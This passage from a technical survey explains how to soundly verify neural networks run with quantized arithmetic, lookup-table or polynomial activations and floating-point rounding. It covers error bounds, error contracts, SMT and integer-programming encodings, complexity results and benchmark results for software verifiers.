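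A proved error bound can replace the check. Examples are the interpolation error formula plus the rounding error, the half-ulp limit of a correctly rounded function, and TOSA's error limit for conforming chips.

The constant is valid only over the range for which it was established. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, separate rounding error from clipping error. Rounding error is at most half a step, but clipping error grows without limit as a number moves further outside the range. In their example, with a scale of 0.1, a zero point of 10 and codes from 0 to 255, 3.75 is rounded to 3.8, an error of 0.05, while 30 is clipped to 24.5, the largest value the codes can represent, an error of 5.5.

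Inputs beyond the end of a lookup table cause little error for sigmoid, because the curve is nearly flat there, but they can cause large errors for GELU. A GELU table that stops at 8 returns about 8 for an input of 12, where the exact value is about 12.

The range must therefore hold for the pre-activations of $g$. If a verifier has shown that a pre-activation of $f$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the corresponding pre-activation of $g$ can lie outside that interval by up to $\|W_\ell\|d_{\ell-1}+\rho_\ell$. The engineer widens the interval by this amount and checks that the error constant holds on the wider interval. This is not circular because the widening depends only on the error of the previous layer.

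### The error of an approximate softmax

Softmax needs its own derivation because every output depends on the whole row. Let $E_i$ be the exact exponentials, and suppose that the software computes $E_i(1+\delta_i)$ with $|\delta_i|\le e<1$. The weight that it gives to position $i$ is

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{E_i(1+\delta_i)}{\sum_j E_j(1+\delta_j)}.$$

The numerator is at most $(1+e)E_i$ and the denominator is at least $(1-e)\sum_jE_j$. Exchanging the two extremes gives the lower bound, so

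$$\frac{1-e}{1+e}\;\le\;\frac{\tilde p_i}{p_i}\;\le\;\frac{1+e}{1-e}.$$

For FlashAttention-4's cubic, $e$ is about 0.000088, so a weight can change by at most 0.018%. For the crude exponential Rowmax-H15, $e$ is 0.26, so a weight can change by a factor of at most 1.70. Its errors range from 16% too small to 26% too large, and using these two limits separately reduces the bound to $1.26/0.84=1.5$.

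In absolute terms, a weight changes by at most about $e/2$. The largest change occurs when the weight is about one half and its error has the opposite sign to all the others. The same limit applies to the combined weight of any group of positions, so an attention layer's average changes by at most about $e/2$ times the difference between the largest and smallest values it averages. With the cubic, that is less than 0.005% of the difference.

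Errors from earlier layers enter through the scores. If each score is off by at most $t$, every exponential changes by a factor between $\exp(-t)$ and $\exp(t)$, and a weight changes by a factor of at most $\exp(2t)$, or about 2% for $t=0.01$.

These bounds leave out the error from rounding the sum, the division and the stored weights, which can be the largest part of the total error. The 8-bit softmax whose weights total 1.95 would have the same problem with exact exponentials. The relative error bound is also useless if the code skips scores far below the maximum, as one Android version does, because replacing an exponential with 0 is a relative error of 1. An engineer would have to bound the total weight of the skipped positions instead.

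### Murray's bound for floating-point networks

The recursion above is only as useful as the bounds on rounding that go into it. Murray has worked out such bounds in full for ReLU networks in floating point and built a certifier on them. The method measures errors by the Euclidean length of the whole error vector. If $D_\ell$ bounds that length after layer $\ell$, then

$$D_\ell=L\bigl(\|W_\ell\|_2+\kappa_\ell\,\||W_\ell|\|_2\bigr)D_{\ell-1}+L\bigl(\kappa_\ell\,\||W_\ell|\|_2\,R_{\ell-1}+u\,\|b_\ell\|_2\bigr),$$

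apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here $\|W\|_2$ is the most that the matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector, $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights, and $R_{\ell-1}$ bounds the length of the previous layer's exact output. The constant $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision, and $\kappa_\ell$ is about $(n+1)u$ for neurons with $n$ inputs. With 784 inputs, $\kappa_\ell$ is about 0.000047.

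The first part of the formula carries the old error forward, and the second adds the new rounding error. The error starts at 0 because the input is already a floating-point number. The rounding model holds for every order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the proof fixes one order. The model also assumes that no number overflows, so Murray checks each layer for overflow before using the bound for the next layer.

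To certify an image $x$, the margin that the running network computes, $\hat m(x)$, must satisfy

$$\hat m(x)>L_m\varepsilon+E_x+E_{\mathrm{ball}},$$

where $L_m$ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin, $E_x$ bounds the margin's rounding error at $x$, and $E_{\mathrm{ball}}$ does so for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Two error terms are necessary because the executed network has no Lipschitz constant. The argument goes from $g$ to $f$ at the perturbed image, uses the constant to move from there to $x$ within $f$, and returns to $g$ at $x$.

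The extra terms cost some certificates. Murray also tried a version that runs the network in double precision and uses the measurements to tighten the bounds without losing soundness. The shares of test inputs certified in single precision were:

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding bound | Bound with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
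| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the margin that the certifier already requires grows with $\varepsilon$. The ratio of input length to $\varepsilon$ is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture. In 16-bit floating point, the bound is so loose that the method certifies nothing.

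Murray's theory requires activations that a computer evaluates without rounding. ReLU, the absolute value and a piecewise-linear version of tanh qualify, but sigmoid and tanh do not. Murray expects that allowing them would add one term to the bound. For a layer of $m$ activations, each with an error of at most $e$, the new term would be $e\sqrt m$, the maximum length of the layer's error vector. For 512 sigmoids, it would be about 0.000002 in single precision, where $e$ is 0.0000001, and about 0.08 with the 8-bit table, where $e$ is 0.0036.

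To bound $R_\ell$, the theory also assumes that an activation returns 0 at 0. Sigmoid doesn't satisfy this assumption, since $\sigma(0)=0.5$. But its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a vector of $m$ outputs has Euclidean norm at most $\sqrt m$, which can be used to bound $R_\ell$ instead.

Two rounding analyses allow for error in the activations. As Murray describes them, Beuzeville and colleagues show that the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights, and El Arar and colleagues bound the error component by component to find the sums that need higher precision. Both bound the error of a single run on a given input and assume no overflow. A robustness proof would have to extend them to every input in a region.

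### Bounds on quantization error

A general recursion treats the errors of different neurons as unrelated. Specialised tools get tighter bounds by analysing the original network and its quantized version together, because subtracting separately computed output ranges would lose too much precision. For example, if $f$'s output lies between 2 and 3 and $g$'s is always 0.1 higher, subtracting the ranges only bounds $g - f$ between −0.9 and 1.1.

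*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) checks whether the two networks' scores differ by less than a chosen $\varepsilon$ at every quantized input in a region. It first propagates an interval for the difference through the layers. A ReLU can be always on, always off or undecided over the region. Its quantized counterpart has six such patterns because it can also clamp at the top, which gives 18 combinations to handle. If the resulting interval is too wide to settle the question, a mixed-integer solver decides it exactly.

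In the small worked example in *QEBVerif*, the largest difference is 0.067 when both weights and activations are quantized, and 0.044 when only weights are. Ignoring activation rounding would miss about a third of the error in this example. *QEBVerif* covers networks of 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to 4 to 10 bits. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) also defines the error over a whole input set, but quantizes only the weights and biases.

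For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the predicted class, which is not enough to transfer a robustness proof because another class's score could rise. If every score moves by less than $\varepsilon$, a margin of $2\varepsilon$ on $f$ is enough.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen bound something closer to what a user needs. They define a quantized classifier's confidence as the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. For each class $c$, they look for the highest confidence with which the quantized network can choose $c$ while the original chooses another class:

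$$d_c=\max_x\;\mathrm{conf}_g(x)\quad\text{such that } g \text{ chooses } c \text{ and } f \text{ does not}.$$

If the quantized network chooses $c$ with a confidence above $d_c$, the original would have chosen $c$ too. This holds for every input, not only those near a test image, and comparing the confidence with $d_c$ at run time takes almost no computation.

An exact model of a $b$-bit ReLU needs $b+2$ variables restricted to 0 or 1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reduce this to at most two by enclosing the staircase in a parallelogram that extends half a step above and below the line. The enclosure can make the computed $d_c$ too high, which sends more inputs for correction than necessary but keeps the guarantee.

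For an input below the threshold, their first correction method tries networks with more bits until one gives a guaranteed answer. On average, it used 3.8 times less computation than the original network, and it always returned the original's label. So if $f$ gives every image in a region the same label, the corrected system does too, whatever the margin was. The second method uses only low-precision networks. It used 4.1 times less computation than the original and matched it on 99.994% of test inputs, but it doesn't guarantee a match for every input.

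Their analysis treats the original network as a function on real numbers and leaves out rounding in the remaining floating-point steps. It also assumes ReLU, as does Zhang, Song and Sun's. In principle, the same kind of analysis could handle a sigmoid table by treating it as a staircase around a curve instead of a line. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) looks for the lowest precision at which the winning class stays the same, without using error bounds on the scores.

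### Reusing part of a proof

The technique known in the literature as "proof transfer" works differently. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) speeds up the verification of approximate networks by reusing intermediate results. Its tool, FANC, builds templates, which are regions at a middle layer of the original network where every point leads to a safe output.

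In their example, a template allows the two values at the middle layer to range from 0.5 to 3.5 and from −2 to 1. Each time the developer changes the weights, FANC makes two checks:

1. It runs the verifier on the rest of the new network to check that the template still leads only to safe outputs.
2. It runs the verifier on the first layers to check that the input region ends up inside the template. If so, the property holds, and many input regions can share the same template.

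Before either check, FANC runs the original test input through the first layers of both networks and uses the difference to choose directions in which to stretch the template. If a region still falls outside the template, the verifier continues to the output layer as it would without templates. Reuse sped up verification of quantized networks by a factor of up to 4.1, with a median of 1.55. In one test on an MNIST network with a simple interval verifier, however, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) measured a speed-up of only 1.02 with the existing strategy, because few regions fell inside a template. A strategy tuned on sample runs raised the speed-up to 1.40.

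Ugare and colleagues measure how close the networks are by taking the largest relative difference at any layer over a set of sample inputs. This number predicts whether the templates will be useful, but the proof does not depend on it. FANC still analyses the approximate network, so its result applies to that network as the verifier models it. If the developer replaced a sigmoid with a table, the verifier would need correct bounds for the table before reusing templates could help.

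### What the proof should be about

Researchers disagree about whether a proof should start from the smooth network. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should analyse the deployed network itself. Their objection is more about the variable order of operations than the size of rounding errors, so analysing the smooth network in exact arithmetic would not address it.

They also describe when an analysis of $g$ is sound. In a deterministic environment, a verifier that propagates intervals can follow the device's order of operations, precision and rounding rules, so that its bounds contain the computed output. Their study did not include such a verifier. According to slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts maker whose joint project with the University of Szeged supported the research, the group has since built two such verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which handle different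 orders of addition.

The alternative keeps the proof about $f$ and adds an error contract, a proved limit on how far the implementation may deviate. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert do this for networks that control vehicles in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025). They first prove that the vehicle stays safe indefinitely even if every command is off by as much as $\delta$. The Daisy compiler then chooses the number of bits for each variable so that the fixed-point program stays within $\delta$ of the real-valued network.

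In the introductory example, a robot approaches a wall and the contract allows an error of up to 0.25 in its speed. A 32-bit program has a worst-case error of 0.0000054 and takes 68 clock cycles. Because the contract allows a much larger error, Daisy can use at most 17 bits and reduce the time to 30 cycles. For a cruise-control network with more than 12,000 parameters, allowing for errors increased the verification time from about 2 minutes to 9.3 minutes.

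Some proofs about $f$ leave no room for error. Suppose the robot can only move towards the wall or stand still, and may choose any speed at which it does not hit the wall before its next decision. This rule is safe in exact arithmetic. But once the robot is at the wall, any error that gives it a slightly positive speed causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still move the robot forward until it hits the wall. Teuber and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in a published cruise-control model, which relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They had to revise the model before its safety proof could carry over to any implementation.

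A proof about $f$ with a valid error contract is itself a proof about $g$, so the two approaches disagree less than they appear to. A contract remains valid under order-dependent addition if its error bound covers every order. The hardest network that Szász and colleagues built contains a neuron that adds 512 ones, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$. In single precision, the sum can be 512 or 0, depending on the order. A standard rounding bound of the kind Murray uses allows an error of about 1,028 for this sum. A contract built on that bound would cover both results and prevent the sabotaged network from being certified, even if nobody had located the sabotage.

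Szász and colleagues allow for this approach, mentioning fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative in which a bounded rounding error makes verification sound in practice. Their criticism applies to a proof about $f$ that has no contract, or whose contract assumes a single order of addition when the device may use another. A contract for an approximated activation must also include the table or polynomial, specify the version that runs, and cover the full range of pre-activations in $g$.

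Others would skip the contract because ordinary errors are too small to matter. The best support for this view is Murray's search for counterexamples, which refuted none of the certificates of real test images for single-precision networks as trained. Murray concludes that ignoring rounding is sound in practice for those models, inputs and distances, but "only because the rounding errors are tiny", which a real-arithmetic certifier never checks. The view therefore depends on weights from a trusted source, accurate arithmetic and certificates with margin to spare, and even under those conditions it is well supported but not proved.

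An 8-bit or coarsely interpolated activation is too inaccurate to meet those conditions. Even for single-precision ReLU networks, there is little reason to assume they are met without checking, since Murray's check takes at most 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

For approximated activations, a contract is the natural first thing to try, because it keeps the existing proof and each activation's error is easy to establish. In the example with two sigmoids, comparing them directly with the table was enough. In a deep network with large weights, the bound will often exceed the margin even though the executed network is safe. An engineer who still needs a proof must then analyse $g$ itself, where the table's errors have definite values and signs and cannot all take their worst values at once.

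## Verifying the executed arithmetic directly

To analyse $g$ itself, an engineer gives a solver the same tables, shifts and rounding steps that the device uses. For integer networks this is usually a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays or bit patterns has a solution. The engineer writes the formula so that any solution gives a permitted input that violates the property, which can then be replayed on the device. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds for the encoded arithmetic.

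### Encoding a table

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes an integer layer in three steps. The processor adds up the products of weights and inputs, shifts the sum right to rescale it, and clamps the result between 0 and $2^N-1$. The clamp is also the activation function, a ReLU with a capped output. In a layer with a sigmoid table, the rescaling is followed by a lookup, which is most simply encoded as a chain of if-then-else cases.

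Take a classifier with one input $x$ and two classes. Class A scores $\sigma(x)$, class B scores $\sigma(0.75x+0.2109)$, and the claim is that A wins for every input from 1 to 1.25. On the device, $x$ has scale 1/16, so its codes $q$ run from 16 to 20, and both sigmoids use the 8-bit table with input scale 1/16 from the earlier examples. The pre-activation code for B is $(24q+108)/32$ rounded to the nearest integer, which the processor gets by adding 16 and shifting right by 5 bits. This is the complete query in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for such solvers:

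```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const q (_ BitVec 16))
(define-fun p () (_ BitVec 16)
  (bvashr (bvadd (bvmul (_ bv24 16) q) (_ bv124 16)) (_ bv5 16)))
(define-fun T ((c (_ BitVec 16))) (_ BitVec 16)
  (ite (= c (_ bv15 16)) (_ bv184 16)
  (ite (= c (_ bv16 16)) (_ bv187 16)
  (ite (= c (_ bv17 16)) (_ bv190 16)
  (ite (= c (_ bv18 16)) (_ bv193 16)
  (ite (= c (_ bv19 16)) (_ bv196 16)
                         (_ bv199 16)))))))
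(assert (bvsle (_ bv16 16) q))
(assert (bvsle q (_ bv20 16)))
(assert (bvsle (T q) (T p)))
(check-sat)
```

Here `(_ bv24 16)` is the number 24 stored in 16 bits, `bvashr` shifts right, `bvsle` means "less than or equal to", and `ite` means if-then-else. The function `T` lists the table's outputs in steps of 1/256 for codes 15 to 20, the only ones this network can reach. The last assertion states that A fails to win. The correct answer is `unsat`, meaning that no such input exists:

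| Input code | Code for B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 187 | 184 |
| 17 | 16 | 190 | 187 |
| 18 | 17 | 193 | 190 |
| 19 | 18 | 196 | 193 |
| 20 | 18 | 199 | 193 |

A transfer argument with the earlier error bounds would fail at $x=1$, where the smooth network's margin is only 0.0077 but the bounds allow an error of 0.0020 in A's score and 0.0098 in B's. The direct query succeeds because rounding at that input happens to lower B's pre-activation code from 15.375 to 15, which helps A. Running the network on all five inputs would be quicker, but the same kind of query also works when there are too many inputs to list.

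Integer linear programming can express the same table. *QVIP* (2022) treats a quantized activation as a staircase and gives each step its own variable $v_j$, restricted to 0 or 1. If step $j$ returns $T_j$ for every code from $l_j$ to $u_j$, then

$$\sum_j v_j=1,\qquad \sum_j l_jv_j\le p\le\sum_j u_jv_j,\qquad t=\sum_j T_jv_j$$

forces $t$ to be the table's output for code $p$. *QVIP* uses this for ReLU-like activations, but nothing in the constraints depends on the shape of the curve. The 45 codes at the top of the 8-bit sigmoid table, which all return the same value, need only one variable between them. The rescaling step also becomes a pair of inequalities, $32p\le24q+124\le32p+31$.

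The choice of constraints affects how fast the solver runs. The solver starts by letting each $v_j$ take fractional values, and the more closely this relaxed problem matches the real one, the fewer cases the solver has to split it into. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (2022) compared a tighter formulation for staircases, the Cayley embedding, with the common "big-M" formulation, which switches constraints off by adding a large constant. On networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the tighter formulation always gave better bounds when the verifier solved only the relaxed problem, and it was usually faster.

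### Interpolation, polynomials and library code

An interpolating table adds a multiplication. In the 16-bit format described earlier, let $i$ be the segment and $r$, from 0 to 127, the position within it. With a stored value $B_i$, a difference $D_i$ to the next value and rounding to the nearest integer, the output is

$$t=B_i+\left\lfloor\frac{D_i\,r+64}{128}\right\rfloor.$$

For $B_i=1000$, $D_i=37$ and $r=50$, this gives 1014. $D_i$ is constant within a segment, so a linear solver can treat each segment as one case, with the rounding written as inequalities like those above. A chip that rounds differently needs a different formula, even if it has the same table.

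An integer polynomial needs no cases, apart from the clipping of large inputs, but it multiplies variables by each other. With an input scale of 0.01, I-BERT's GELU takes a positive code $q$ up to 250 and computes

$$q\,\bigl[(q-251)^2-138506\bigr].$$

At $q=100$ the result is −11,570,500, which represents 0.8354. Linear solvers cannot handle this product of variables exactly, but a bit-vector solver can, because it turns each multiplication into a circuit of logic gates.

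The bit vectors must have the same width as the chip's registers. With a finer input scale of 0.001, the last multiplication overflows a 32-bit register for inputs from 0.246 upwards, so the chip needs a wider register. A solver that used integers of unlimited size would not detect this overflow. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which encodes small quantized networks for the solver Bitwuzla, makes its bit vectors wide enough to rule out overflow, which is correct only if the device also avoids it. It also speeds up the solver by regrouping sums to avoid negative numbers, which Bitwuzla handled slowly, and by replacing each multiplication by a weight with shifts and additions, so that $24q$ becomes $16q+8q$. This replacement does not help with a square, because neither factor is a constant.

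If the device calls a math library, the engineer can give a software verifier the library's C source along with the network. The verifier has to model the range reduction, the polynomial and the changes to the exponent bits, with the correct rounding after every operation.

### Sena and colleagues' method and QNNVerifier

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, start from C code for the whole network. An `assume` statement restricts the inputs to the region, and an `assert` statement after the last layer specifies the property to verify. Each addition and multiplication becomes a call to a function that models fixed-point arithmetic with a chosen number of integer and fractional bits. Interval analysis computes bounds for every neuron, which are added to the program as further `assume` statements. The software verifier ESBMC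 then translates the program into a formula for an SMT solver.

Their introductory example shows how much depends on the details of the fixed-point model. The network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+4x_2),$$

and its output must be at least 2.7. At $x_1=0.749$ and $x_2=0.498$, the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, dropping the excess digits of the inputs gives 47/64 and 31/64, and the output falls to 2.6875, which violates the property. (The paper prints 2.6867, a number that six fractional bits cannot represent.) Rounding the inputs to the nearest code instead gives 48/64 and 32/64, an output of 2.75, and no violation. A model with the right number of bits and the wrong rounding rule can therefore give the wrong verdict.

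Sena and colleagues replace sigmoid and tanh with lookup tables, because SMT solvers handle smooth functions very slowly. They also prove how many entries are enough. Suppose that the table has $N$ equally spaced samples over an interval of length $L$, and that the function's slope never exceeds $\lambda$. Neighbouring samples are $L/(N-1)$ apart, so replacing an input with an adjacent sample changes the output by at most $\lambda L/(N-1)$. To keep this error within $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

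$$N\ge1+\frac{L\lambda}{\varepsilon}.$$

The sigmoid has $\lambda=1/4$. On the interval from −20 to 20, an error of 0.01 requires $1+40\times0.25/0.01=1001$ entries, and outside the interval the table returns a constant. The theorem allows rounding to either neighbouring sample, but rounding to the nearest one halves the error, so 501 entries would be enough.

*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source implementation of this method. It accepts networks in several formats, including ONNX, and comes with sigmoid and tanh tables with an error of at most 0.002. Among the SMT solvers tested, Yices was considerably faster than Bitwuzla and Boolector, and Z3 failed to complete most runs.

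These are the verifier's own tables, and they may differ from the device's. The 1,001-entry table, for example, stores the exact sigmoid value at $x=1$, 0.7311. If the other steps are exact, a verifier with this table proves that the earlier toy network $h(x)=3\sigma(x)-2.192$ is positive for every input from 1 to 2, with a smallest value of 0.0012. On a device with TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit table, $h(1)$ is −0.0006, so the proof does not hold there even though the verifier modelled an integer-style lookup.

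Real devices also use tables of different sizes. *JOMP* (2026), a quantization method for neural video codecs, gives the example of a sigmoid table with 8,192 entries between −16 and 16, stored as 32-bit integers. By the same theorem, its error is at most about 0.001, a tenth of the bound for the 1,001-entry table, not counting rounding in the stored values.

Sena and colleagues recognise the problem and advise making $\varepsilon$ much smaller than one step of the fixed-point format. The tables in QNNVerifier do not meet that condition even for 8-bit outputs, since their $\varepsilon$ of 0.002 is about half of a 1/256 step. Using the device's own table is more reliable, and QNNVerifier lets users supply one. Otherwise the engineer has to bound the difference between the two tables and carry that bound through the network.

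The sums raise a similar problem. QNNVerifier requires one number format for the whole network, and its model converts every product to that format before adding it, but TensorFlow Lite rescales only the total, with a different scale for each layer. To get a proof about TensorFlow Lite, an engineer would have to write TensorFlow Lite's procedure in C instead of using QNNVerifier's built-in model.

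### The complexity of verifying quantized networks

Nobody has proved unconditionally that an algorithm can settle every claim about a network with exact sigmoids. Integer arithmetic removes this obstacle because an integer network has finitely many inputs. A computer could in principle try them all, but the time this takes remains a difficulty.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long running time, and most researchers believe that it is larger than NP. Since exact ReLU verification is NP-complete, they concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute the increase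 to the bit-level properties instead. Their own results show that it depends on two conditions together:

| Number format | Property made of linear inequalities | Bit-level property |
|---|---|---|
| The network is already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format given as part of the query | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any floating-point format given as part of the query | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, with a higher upper limit |

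The hardness proof by Henzinger and colleagues relies on networks whose neurons hold $2^k$-bit numbers. The query stays short because it only has to state the width of these numbers, not write them out. A query about an 8-bit network on a particular chip involves no such large numbers, so it falls in the first row.

The first row is in NP because, if a violation exists, someone can guess the violating input, run the network on it and check the output in polynomial time. Alsmann and colleagues state their results for ReLU and say that they extend to other piecewise-linear activations. The NP argument relies only on the network running in polynomial time, so it also applies to a sigmoid table or an integer polynomial.

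Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued solvers. This result concerns the worst case, and quantized networks can still be harder to verify in practice. A ReLU has two linear pieces, while its 8-bit version can have hundreds of steps, which Henzinger and colleagues explain makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Their own solver fixes values it can work out in advance, gives each variable as few bits as possible and removes repeated bit-level calculations. Together these changes made it more than a thousand times faster than earlier tools for quantized networks, though only for capped ReLUs.

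Verification looks harder for networks that take a graph as input. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) proves the result stated in its title. Its experiments extracted 8-bit weights from a trained graph network and passed them to ESBMC.

### Software verifiers on neural network code

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the source of the single-function tests described earlier, measures how well general software verifiers handle floating-point networks. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 C programs, each with a property to check, and where possible established beforehand whether the property held. The programs range from single activations to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight verifiers each had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for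 3%.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

The only errors CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer made were reports of violations that do not exist, which waste an engineer's time but do not certify an unsafe program. PeSCo's ten errors were more serious because it declared unsafe programs safe.

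The success rate fell as the programs grew. The average verifier solved 42% of the programs with one small layer, 25% of those about a single activation, and less than 10% in every category of complete networks. In one category of networks with two hidden layers, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 programs, and ten of those 16 had layers only four neurons wide.

Mathematical functions caused much of the trouble, because many verifiers have no model of functions such as `expf`. For the 180 programs that call such functions, Manino and colleagues also tried supplying the source code of two libraries, Musl and the correctly rounded CORE-MATH:

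| Verifier | Definite verdicts without source | With Musl | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 169 | 57 | 120 |
| Pinaka | 127 | 58 | 67 |
| ESBMC | 66 | 54 | 35 |
| UAutomizer | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 3 | 37 | 7 |
| CPAChecker | 0 | 27 | 4 |

CBMC and Pinaka gave fewer verdicts with Musl, but their results improved because almost all of the wrong verdicts disappeared, while the number of correct ones hardly changed. They had probably been allowing the unknown functions to return impossible values, and so reported violations that no real library could produce. CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more often with Musl, but most of their verdicts were wrong. ESBMC did slightly worse with either library, presumably because it had more code to analyse.

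The scoring assumes that the library functions are correctly rounded, which Musl's are not. A verdict scored as wrong in the Musl column could therefore be right about Musl if a small rounding error can break the property.

QNNVerifier also runs on ESBMC, yet Sena and colleagues report verifying networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. This is probably because their method replaces the activations with tables and bounds every neuron before ESBMC starts, whereas the benchmark gave ESBMC the plain program. The two sets of test problems also differ, so the results do not measure how much this preparation helps.

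Progress since then has been uneven. At its worst, in the 2022–2023 versions, ESBMC returned 295 wrong verdicts because of a faulty algorithm that its developers discovered only after the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but gave ten wrong results. The 2026 version gave no wrong results but solved only 114 programs.

### TorchLean

Another approach is to define the network inside a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, do this in the proof assistant Lean. A developer writes the network once, as a graph of operations, and can then interpret the same graph with different kinds of numbers:

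- Real numbers give the smooth network $f$.
- Rounded real numbers, where each operation is exact and a rounding step follows it, are convenient for proving bounds on rounding error.
- A bit-level model of 32-bit floating point reproduces the IEEE 754 standard, including infinities, signed zeros and undefined results.

George and colleagues proved that the rounded-number model and the bit-level model agree for basic arithmetic, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined. An error bound proved for rounded numbers therefore also holds for the bit-level model.

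The link from the bit-level model to a chip is an explicit contract. For an operation $\tau$, such as a matrix product on a GPU, the contract states that

$$\mathrm{native}_\tau(x)\approx[\![\tau]\!]_{\mathrm{Float32}}(x),$$

where the left side is what the GPU code returns and the right side is the result that the formal definition gives. Depending on the operation, "≈" means either identical bits or agreement within a stated tolerance. The contract also lists its conditions, including the memory layout, the rounding mode and the order of summation. If developers have only tested the agreement, TorchLean records it as an assumption. Anyone who reads the final theorem can then see which parts Lean has proved and which parts depend on the GPU code.

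For approximated activations, the guarantee depends mostly on the contract. An exponential is not basic arithmetic, so TorchLean can call an external library, Arb/FLINT, for an interval guaranteed to contain the smooth function's exact value. The proof does not cover whether a GPU's exponential instruction stays close to that function, so the contract has to. TorchLean also has theorems that FlashAttention's tile-by-tile calculation is equivalent to ordinary attention, but they concern the specification and do not cover the cubic polynomial that FlashAttention-4 uses for some of its exponentials. A developer could add a device's sigmoid table as a new operation with its own definition, but would then have to prove bounds for it.

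Exact arithmetic in Lean is slow. When George and colleagues ran part of a method for verifying neural controllers, it took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in Lean's bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. To save time, their checks on networks for handwritten digits instead used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose behavior cannot be proved in Lean. The best of these checks confirmed 6 of 30 properties, while an external verifier found bounds for 13. The six confirmations therefore depend on an unproved assumption about how Lean's floating-point arithmetic runs.

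### What direct verification cannot yet cover

A solver can only encode arithmetic that somebody has described. Recording every output of an undocumented activation, such as one on Apple's Neural Engine, does not show how the chip rounds the sums around it. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) specifies every operation of a chip design for language models to the bit, including accumulator widths, clamping and table lookups, so that a software model can match the hardware byte for byte. A verifier could use such a specification as its definition of $g$.

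Open source code does not fully solve the problem, because one runtime can contain several versions of an operation. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) found that TensorFlow Lite's default code on a desktop computer gives different results from its reference code. The study therefore compared the microcontroller with the reference code and required all six 8-bit outputs to be identical. It also counted outputs at −128 or 127, because clamping to those limits can hide a difference, and compared checksums of 52 intermediate layers. These checks revealed defects. Such checks are sensible before relying on a proof about the reference code, although they cover only the images tested.

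In floating point, a direct proof must also account for the order of addition. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways, and a pre-activation may have thousands of terms. If the device does not fix the order, the solver has to consider every order or use an error bound. Exact integer sums do not depend on the order, provided that none overflows. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a program that runs language models entirely in integers, including softmax and normalisation. Its results are identical wherever each operation runs, so comparing a single hash is enough to check a calculation spread over several machines.

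Most "8-bit" language models still mix integers with floating point. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) studies cases where two GPU programs for the same 8-bit model give different results. The integer sums are exact under stated conditions, which helps narrow the search for the cause to the scaling around them, but the paper stresses that 8-bit arithmetic does not make a whole model reproducible. It also reports that researchers have formalised the matrix multiplication of successive NVIDIA-style tensor cores for SMT solvers, so verifiers are starting to be able to model part of this arithmetic. FlashAttention-4 is harder to verify, because a single softmax row combines a known polynomial with an undocumented instruction.

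Size is the hardest limit. Most verifiers fail on networks much smaller than the largest in NeuroCodeBench, which have 170,000 parameters, and current language models have billions. For now, bit-exact solvers are more useful for small integer networks, such as those on microcontrollers, or for one component of a larger system.
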